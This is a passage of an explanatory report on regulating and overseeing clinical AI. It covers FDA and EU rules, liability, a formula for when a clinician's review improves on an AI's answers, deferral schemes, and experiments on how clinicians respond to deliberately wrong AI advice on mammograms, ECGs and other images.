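| Tool | Criterion 1: no images or signals | Criterion 2: medical information | Criterion 3: recommends, does not direct | Criterion 4: basis open to review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
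| Guideline matcher | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets, if it explains its basis | Exempt |
| Sepsis alarm | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Device |
| Image reader | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets, by assumption | Device |

The guideline matcher uses the diagnosis and other details in a patient's record to find the current treatment guideline for a condition such as influenza or high blood pressure. A clinician can open the guideline and check whether it fits the patient.

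The sepsis alarm also works from information in the record, so it passes the first two criteria. It fails the other two because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A version that analysed hourly pulse and oxygen readings would fail the first two as well, since the FDA treats such readings as a pattern.

The image reader highlights abnormalities and assesses their severity. Analysing an image is enough to make it a device, and no amount of explanation would exempt it. The mammography software described earlier is therefore a device, even if the radiologist checks its marks carefully.

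The FDA's criteria don't match how hard the software's output is to check. The agency regulates software that marks scans but lists patient summaries as exempt, though they take much more work to verify. Hospital chat assistants such as Duke's Scout are hard to classify because users ask them for more than summaries. Covington says the FDA has not explained how the criteria apply to chatbots for clinicians.

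### Authorisation and changes agreed in advance

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. This does not require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, as TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* explains. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trial data.

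According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, compared with 1,451 through the end of 2025. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device improves patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched trial registries and published research for devices cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. TechTarget reports that companies led 32 of the 34 trials. The search probably missed some trials that don't name the cleared product, but it would have to have missed hundreds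 to change this conclusion.

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave a model unchanged even when data drift has made it less accurate. A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem by having the manufacturer describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each could introduce. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The model can stay locked between versions, and any change outside the plan still needs a new review.

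### UpDoc: acting within limits that a clinician sets

UpDoc, the insulin app at level A3 on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale, is an example of how the FDA handles software that acts without case-by-case approval. It could not have qualified for the exemption because it instructs patients.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc works. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the target blood glucose range, and what to do if glucose goes too high or too low. The patient then types or speaks their readings, or connects a glucose meter. UpDoc calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings and gives it to the patient.

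The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin system. The summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software documentation and usability studies, in which patients and clinicians showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. The clearance therefore doesn't establish that UpDoc improves patients' diabetes.

When the company announced the clearance in June 2026, it said that UpDoc uses language models to talk to patients (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In September, Mesko wrote in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA had authorised no device that used one. This conflicts with the company's statement, most likely because someone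 relying on the FDA's public summaries could not have known that UpDoc uses a language model.

According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed formula calculates the dose. This is a sensible form of containment because the same inputs always produce the same dose, which can't exceed the clinician's maximum. But the conversation can supply the inputs, so if a patient says "eighty" and the app records 180, the formula will calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

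UpDoc also has an authorised change plan. Some of the changes it allows are minor, such as adding Spanish, but others affect treatment. The company may raise the maximum dose that clinicians can configure, change how many readings are averaged, and add dosing for meals. It must keep the dosing formula deterministic, pass every test in the plan and notify users. Clinicians who prescribe UpDoc therefore set limits within wider limits that the company can change.

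On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. It suggests grading a device on its clinical significance and its autonomy. Manufacturers would then test the device's competence on benchmarks and confirm it in clinical use, a sequence loosely modelled on how physicians train. The FDA also acknowledges that some users may fail to spot wrong outputs and rely on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

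### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to check products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A guideline matcher that is exempt in the United States could therefore be high-risk in the EU if it uses AI.

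Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Whoever oversees the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
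- stop it.

Hospitals have a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Support matters because a radiologist who has the authority to override a score but only thirty seconds per scan can't provide much oversight.

The European approach is more demanding than the American exemption because it covers the person and the workplace as well as the software, but its treatment of automation bias is still weak. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that alerts could be wrong, and this awareness did little to help them. The Act also sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that a reviewer should catch.

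The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its assessment under medical device law, so manufacturers don't need two separate approvals and can keep one set of technical documents for both laws. The Act also has its own version of the advance change plan. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act.

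Software that a hospital builds for its own use may fall outside these requirements. Saint-Luc in Brussels registered its chart assistant as an in-house device, and notified bodies don't assess in-house devices. On a plain reading of the Act, such an assistant would not be high-risk by this route, even though it may answer the same questions as a high-risk commercial product.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, and until they do, most requirements come from medical device law. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety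 law, such as medical devices. A separate proposal, which the European Commission made in December 2025, would remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements.

### Secure processing under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU law, includes a way for researchers and companies to access health records for purposes such as training and testing algorithms. It came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing data apply only from March 2029. A developer applies to a national health data access body for a permit that states the purpose and the data it covers. The data are anonymous unless the developer can justify using records with codes in place of names.

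Permit holders must work inside a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit can enter, each with their own login, and they see only the data the permit covers. The operator must keep access logs for at least a year. Users can download only non-personal data, and the access body checks what they ask to download. England's secure data environments work in much the same way.

As in England, trained models fit this last rule badly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so an access body could not approve one without checking whether it is anonymous.

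### Patient data sent to a model

The American privacy law HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. A hospital can use a patient's record for treatment without separate permission, and this can include sending it to a language model. If another company runs the model, the hospital needs a business associate agreement like Stanford's with Microsoft. The company can then use the data only as the agreement and HIPAA allow, so it can't train its next product on the data unless they permit it. For most purposes other than treatment, the hospital must also send only the minimum necessary.

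HIPAA stops applying once data are de-identified. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of recognising someone is very small. Free-text notes make the first method difficult, because a doctor may have written a patient's name or job anywhere. HIPAA also generally doesn't cover records that patients themselves paste into a consumer chatbot.

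The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of health data, with exceptions that include care by professionals with a duty of secrecy. A hospital that uses an outside company's model needs a contract that binds the company to the hospital's instructions. The hospital must send no more data than the task needs and usually has to assess the privacy risks beforehand. Further conditions apply if the data leave the EU. The rules still apply when the hospital replaces names with codes, as long as it holds the key.

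Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the same reasoning applies in medicine, a hospital might not escape Article 22 by having a clinician sign whatever the software recommends.

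### Who is liable

In the United States, courts judge malpractice by whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, even when software advised them. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can be liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error. Doctors are in a fairly strong position if they reject a correct recommendation and give the usual care instead.

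Following the software is legally safest when it recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, so doctors have a reason to ignore its unusual recommendations, which is where it could add the most. This incentive may weaken or reverse as AI becomes part of ordinary care, since a patient's lawyer could use the log to show that the doctor dismissed a correct warning. State laws on who may practise medicine also keep clinicians in charge. The law firm McGuireWoods cites these laws as one reason to expect that clinical AI will keep supporting clinicians rather than making decisions independently.

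Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and for choosing or maintaining a tool carelessly. Patients can also sue the manufacturer. Full premarket approval blocks many of these suits, but a 510(k) clearance generally doesn't.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient must show that the software was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. National law still governs the clinician's own liability. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

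### Can the rules assume a careful reviewer?

The case for lighter regulation is partly legal. When the 2022 guidance came out, the attorney Brad Thompson argued that its test for time-critical decisions was not in the statute and was too restrictive for both developers and physicians (BioWorld, *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The FDA rejected a formal petition against the guidance in January 2025, but a year later it loosened some of the positions it had defended.

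Padding a list with options that a doctor knows are wrong does not improve safety. Good decision support prevents errors, as the correct alerts did in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, so delaying it allows errors that it would have prevented. Few cleared devices have been tested in a trial, so sending more software through 510(k) would not necessarily produce much evidence about its effects on patients.

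Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation could harm people. DocNotes' blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) accepts that clinicians should understand a recommendation but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that "automation bias is real".

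That objection is central to Criterion 4, which a manufacturer can meet by making review possible, with a clear label, a list of sources and a summary of the validation study. Whether clinicians then open the sources will depend on how busy they are and how often the software has been right before. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A manufacturer that considers its software exempt doesn't have to submit anything before selling it or file the injury and malfunction reports required of device makers, so the agency might never learn that clinicians had stopped checking.

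The assumption is more reasonable for some tools than others. A guideline matcher that links to the relevant paragraph takes seconds to check, so exempting it seems sensible. The assumption is much harder to defend for a risk score or a single recommended diagnosis, which nobody can check so quickly. Manufacturers of those tools could show wrong recommendations to the intended users and count how many they catch. Researchers have run experiments of this kind, but neither the FDA's criteria nor Article 14 requires manufacturers to do so.

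## When a clinician's review improves on the AI, and when it does not

The number of wrong AI recommendations a clinician must catch to make the review worthwhile depends on how often the clinician and the AI are each right, how often they are both wrong about the same patients, and what the clinician does when they disagree.

### The accuracy of a clinician with AI advice

Suppose a clinician judges a case alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. Before the clinician sees it, there are four possibilities: both are right, only the AI is right, only the clinician is right, or both are wrong.

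Two rates describe how clinicians respond when their first answer differs from the AI's. Reliance on correct advice is how often the clinician adopts the AI's answer when only the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice is how often the clinician keeps their own answer when only the clinician was right. Both require a record of the clinician's first answer. Both exclude cases where the two agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases don't show whether the clinician relied on the AI.

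The accuracy of the clinician with advice is then

$$\text{team accuracy} = b + aR + cS$$

where *b* is the share of cases both get right, *a* the share only the AI gets right, *c* the share only the clinician gets right, *R* the reliance on correct advice and *S* the resistance to wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a version of this formula for errors that are independent.

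The formula assumes that a clinician keeps a right answer when the AI agrees with it, and that a case both get wrong stays wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that can be used to check both assumptions. Physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. The physician and the model were both right in 473 of 736 answers, and physicians then abandoned the right answer in only six of these. Both were wrong in 44, and none of those ended up right. The second assumption is less safe when a clinician can discuss the case with the software, since a discussion can produce an answer that neither had at first.

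### An example with 1,000 patients

In this invented example, the AI alone is right for 870 patients and the clinician alone for 830. Reliance on correct advice is 75% throughout. The last two columns differ only in resistance to wrong advice.

| Before the advice | Patients | Right after review, resistance 75% | Right after review, resistance 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 750 | 750 |
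| Only the AI right | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 860 |

The clinician and the AI together do better than either alone when resistance is 75%. At 25%, they still do better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone. In that case, a hospital that compared its doctors with and without the software would see an improvement from 830 to 860 and might never discover that the doctors' review was making the AI's results worse.

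### The break-even condition

Review improves on the AI when the clinician saves more right answers than they throw away:

$$cS > a(1-R)$$

In the example, the clinician rejects 30 of the AI's 120 correct answers. To improve on the AI, they must keep more than 30 of their own 80 correct answers, which requires a resistance above 37.5%.

Similarly, a clinician does better with the advice than without it when *aR* is greater than *c*(1 − *S*). Both conditions can hold only if *R* + *S* is greater than 1, which means the clinician accepts correct advice more often than incorrect advice. A clinician who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each piece of conflicting advice would score 0.5 on both *R* and *S*, and the resulting accuracy would be midway between the AI's and their own.

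A clinician's review improves on the AI only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases, the clinician is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, only the AI is right for 190 and only the clinician is right for 40. A clinician who rejects the AI's advice in a quarter of those 190 cases loses about 48 right answers, more than the 40 they could save by rejecting its advice whenever only they are right.

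Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, in which people made yes-or-no judgements with AI advice. In 21% of cases only the AI was right, and in 13% only the person was. People adopted 34% of the correct advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. Applying the formula to these averages, people with AI advice were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, but 4.5 points more accurate than they were unaided. Their main problem was rejecting correct advice, the opposite of automation bias.

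*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone.

### Errors that the clinician and the AI share

A clinician's review helps most when the clinician and the AI make errors on different patients. In the 1,000-patient example, both are wrong on 50 patients. Suppose this overlap changed but the accuracies and reliance rates did not. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 22 patients, and the decisions after review would be correct for 914. If both were wrong on 110, the decisions after review would be correct for 870, the same number as for the AI alone.

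There are good reasons to expect clinicians and AI to make some of the same errors. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a software experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. They report the same pattern in mammography, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. A language model may also learn doctors' mistaken habits from the medical text in its training data.

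Physicians and AI can be stronger on different cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared nine physicians with an AI on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI was more accurate on the easier three-quarters of the images, and the physicians were slightly more accurate on the rest.

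Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital count the four kinds of case on its own patients before adopting a tool. They suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence. But this test needs a large number of cases. They calculate that, at typical error rates, even a clinician and tool with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the right answer for 20,000 patients.

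### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose an AI is wrong for 10 patients in 1,000, and a careful reviewer doubts 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The reviewer will doubt 8 wrong answers and about 50 right ones, so roughly six out of seven doubts are mistaken. This happens because right answers far outnumber wrong ones, just as most alarms are false when screening for a rare disease. Overruling the AI at every doubt would do more harm than good, and a reviewer whose doubts usually prove mistaken may start to ignore them.

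Staying alert for errors is also difficult when they are very rare. If one output in 1,000 contains a serious error, a doctor who reviews 20 a day will see one about every ten working weeks. The error may not stand out because, as Amoei and colleagues note, a confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

Time pressure adds to this. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes clinicians in busy settings as already overloaded and often reluctant to spend time interacting with AI. Berger and colleagues warn that people are more likely to default to the AI's suggestion when they are short of time and know it usually outperforms them. A thorough check can also use up any time the software saved.

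### How accuracy can rise along with harmful reversals

A harmful reversal happens when a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. Clinicians working without AI make none, so introducing AI advice will nearly always cause some. Average accuracy still rises if the advice leads to more corrections than harmful reversals.

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In six of those 23 cases, the model had agreed with the physician's original answer, so the advice may not have caused every reversal. In the invented example, lowering resistance from 75% to 25% raises the number of reversals from 20 to 60, but accuracy remains above the unaided clinician's.

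Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. If the corrections mostly spare people an unnecessary test and the reversals mostly lead to missed cancers, patients could be worse off overall.

A better model can even make the combined result worse. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which this happened. One possible explanation is that clinicians trust the better model more. Suppose an update to the AI in the example fixes 10 of its 80 errors that the clinician would have caught, which raises its own score to 880. If clinicians' resistance then falls from 75% to 50% because they trust it more, the score after review drops from 900 to 885.

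### Five ways to arrange the review

The clinician can decide before seeing the AI's answer, as in the sequential workflow described earlier. The clinician must then read every case in full, and people tend to stick to their first opinion. The AI should also answer without seeing the clinician's opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician and in 3% when it answered first.

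If the AI answers first, the clinician can start from its findings and may finish sooner. But the clinician never forms an independent opinion, so the risk of automation bias is greatest in this order.

An AI can also act as a second reader, judging each case separately from the clinician, with another clinician settling any disagreement. Berger and colleagues simulated this with judgements that people had already made. In all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Under the break-even formula, these rates are almost exactly at break-even, so on average the tie-breaker brought accuracy up to about the AI's own. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the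 dataset.

Risk-based sorting uses the AI's score to decide how much human attention a case gets, for example one radiologist for a low-risk mammogram and two for a high-risk one. It saves work where disease is unlikely, but a cancer the AI scores as low-risk gets less scrutiny. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that using a tool to pre-sort cases doesn't relieve the clinician of responsibility for what the tool misses.

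The fifth arrangement is deferral, in which the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a clinician. Farzaneh and colleagues used 414 chest X-rays to compare a simple form of deferral, based on the AI's certainty, with several alternatives.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
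| Physician first, AI decides if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI first, physician decides if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 100 |
| AI as second reader, another physician settles disagreements | 87.1% | 123 |

Letting the AI help unsure physicians achieved little because they were unsure about only 5.6% of the images. The AI was unsure about 20.8%, and the physicians were more accurate than the AI on those images. The top three results are too close to rank, and their margins of error overlap with that of the AI alone. The X-rays all came from one hospital. The study treated the combined opinion of other physicians as the correct answer, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

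### Learned deferral to a clinician

A fixed rule such as "defer when the AI is unsure" doesn't account for whether the clinician would do any better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a model together with a "rejector" that learns from an expert's past decisions when to hand a case to the expert. However, hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model because the version they buy is locked.

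CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, avoids this problem by adding a small second model that reads only the diagnostic AI's confidence score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe how it works:

1. Developers collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion and the true diagnosis.
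2. They estimate, for each score, whether the AI or the clinicians were more likely to be right. A setting controls how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
3. For a new case, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer at scores where the AI has the advantage. At other scores it sends the case to the usual clinical workflow, where clinicians read it without the AI.

Because clinicians never see the AI's opinion on the cases they receive, it can't bias them.

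Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each woman's images, with a third opinion where necessary. CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity. It also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so about two-thirds of the women would have had no human reader.

CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems at detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It gained almost nothing over the two strongest, even when the researchers trained it on the test cases to try to find the best result that any rule based on confidence scores could achieve. The radiologists were much less accurate than these two systems, and the scores didn't identify a group of patients for whom the radiologists did better.

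A confidence score also doesn't help when the AI is confidently wrong, because CoDoC will usually accept the answer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, made deferral more selective by adding a measure of the model's uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36%, with no loss on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) lets a clinician receive AI guidance with a deferred case, which could help out of hours when no specialist is available.

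Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, calls the settings it studied hypothetical. The tests used recorded decisions, so they can't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases that were hard for the AI. Deferral also removes human-in-the-loop review from every case that isn't passed to a clinician. If a woman is given the all-clear without a clinician's approval, the system is at level A3 on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale and no longer counts as decision support.

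### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only correct answers, so it leaves out accountability and patients' preferences. An operation may be the correct recommendation for an 85-year-old who would rather not have it, so someone has to ask what the patient wants.

Clinicians may also know facts missing from the record, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug. In one of Dvijotham and colleagues' American datasets, the radiologists could use three-dimensional breast images when making decisions. An experiment that gives the clinician and the AI the same written case removes this advantage, so it can underestimate how often only the clinician would be right.

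Clinicians may have facts that the AI lacks. This is a strong argument for review by a doctor who has examined the patient, but a weaker one for review by a radiologist who has only the images given to the software. Patients' preferences matter more in choosing a treatment than in reading a scan, and a doctor can discuss them after the AI has made the diagnosis. Accountability is a reason to name a responsible clinician, but it doesn't make the review effective.

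## Experiments with wrong advice on scans, tracings and photographs

Whether a clinician's review improves on an AI depends heavily on what the clinician does when the AI is wrong. This is hard to observe in a hospital, where wrong advice may be rare and may go unnoticed for a long time. Experimenters therefore supply wrong advice deliberately.

Researchers collect cases whose true diagnosis they know from better evidence, such as a CT scan or the agreement of several specialists. They attach advice to each case, make it wrong in a chosen share of cases, and usually let participants believe that all of it comes from a working AI. Then they compare participants' answers on cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice.

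That comparison can mislead because the wrongly advised cases may be harder. Having readers also assess the same cases without AI solves this problem and gives a better count of the errors the AI caused. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with breast-imaging residents, counts every response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes that some readers would have made alone.

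*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye on 20 chest X-rays, some of them with a collapsed lung. The AI's output was correct every time. When doctors had first ruled out a collapsed lung in a subtle case, they ordered a CT scan after 62% of the AI's alerts. This is a useful measure of reliance on correct advice, but because a doctor who believed everything the AI said would have scored 100%, it can't show whether doctors would reject wrong advice.

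### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The category the system suggested was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

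| Readers | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Out of 12 mammograms that came with wrong advice, an inexperienced reader therefore got two or three right and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic leads to unnecessary tests.

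Every group of readers also departed from correct advice, choosing the wrong category for nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with it. If those rates hold for the 28 correctly advised mammograms in the second set, inexperienced readers got about 62% of that set right. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. Only the very experienced readers, at about 71%, did at least that well.

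Dratsch and colleagues used invented suggestions rather than a real AI's, which let them control exactly which ones were wrong, but an invented mistake may be more or less convincing than a real one. Sánchez points out that wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate could have inflated the effect, or reduced it by giving readers more chances to notice that the system was unreliable.

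The radiologists also read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure their unaided accuracy. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore doesn't directly measure how much wrong advice lowered accuracy. The result is strong evidence that wrong suggestions sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it's a poor guide to how many errors this would cause in a screening programme.

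### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten National Health Service breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of the examinations and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

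These are omission errors, as in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. The readers judged the same images both ways, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall.

Their eye movements changed much less than their answers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, reports 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second on the missed cancers with AI and 0.47 without. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the sensitivity. Perhaps readers looked at the tumour and judged it less suspicious because the software had not marked it, but an overall fixation rate doesn't show where they looked.

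Prompts may also slow readers down. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. Some of that difference may come from the images, since a breast with many suspicious areas takes longer to read anyway.

### Computer readings of heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and most modern machines print a suggested diagnosis on it. Doctors were dealing with wrong suggestions well before current AI. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) started from the premise that computer misreadings are common and make physicians' own readings worse. In the study, 105 hospital residents interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment.

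In a later experiment, reported in *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties interpreted 100 tracings with no suggestion, with one, and with four. The single suggestion was deliberately wrong half the time. It raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, whereas four suggestions improved accuracy.

This lends some support to the FDA's warning about single answers, which the agency dropped in January 2026. But a longer list is also more likely to contain the right answer, so the improvement doesn't prove that the fellows thought harder.

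*Automation bias in medicine* analyses 9,000 ECG readings by cardiology and other fellows. Thirty fellows reading 100 tracings three times would produce exactly that number, so the paper probably reuses the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The non-cardiologists agreed with the computer more often than the cardiologists did. Wrong suggestions lowered the fellows' confidence, which suggests that they sometimes sensed a conflict but couldn't resolve it. Their confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right.

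### Ear infections, limb X-rays and autism records

Three newer experiments extend the method to other tasks and other kinds of clinician.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases with wrong advice | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum photographs | 259 doctors and medical students | 3 of 21 | 67% unaided, 83% with AI | 41% unaided, 25% with AI |
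| Limb X-rays | 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 | 49% unaided, 63% with AI | 62% unaided, 58% with AI |
| Autism records | 21 clinicians and trainees | 2 of 8 | 62.5% with AI | 40% with AI |

The largest experiment used photographs of eardrums. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs as a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They judged all the photographs first without AI support and then again, in a new order, with invented AI probabilities beside them. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, still below the fictitious AI's 86%.

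In the unaided round, participants got only 41% of the three photographs that later came with wrong advice right, so these photographs were harder than the others. With the AI, accuracy was 58 points lower on these three than on the others, but the wrong advice itself lowered accuracy by 16 points. The choice of images may also partly explain the large gaps in the mammography experiment.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real AI that had worked well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Radiographers and radiography students each judged three examinations of an arm or hand for signs of injury or disease. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with correct AI output and fell by 4.8 with wrong output, but only the rise was statistically significant.

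These participants may have had little confidence in their own judgement. Their unaided accuracy on a yes-or-no question was 52%, close to chance, and many viewed the images on a phone.

The autism experiment used the same design, but with written records. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave clinicians and trainees four real cases each, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The figure for wrong advice is based on ten decisions, so this preprint adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

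### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

When the AI is wrong, experienced readers usually do better than less experienced ones, but they would probably have done better without the AI too. So the useful comparison is how far each group's accuracy falls from its own unaided level.

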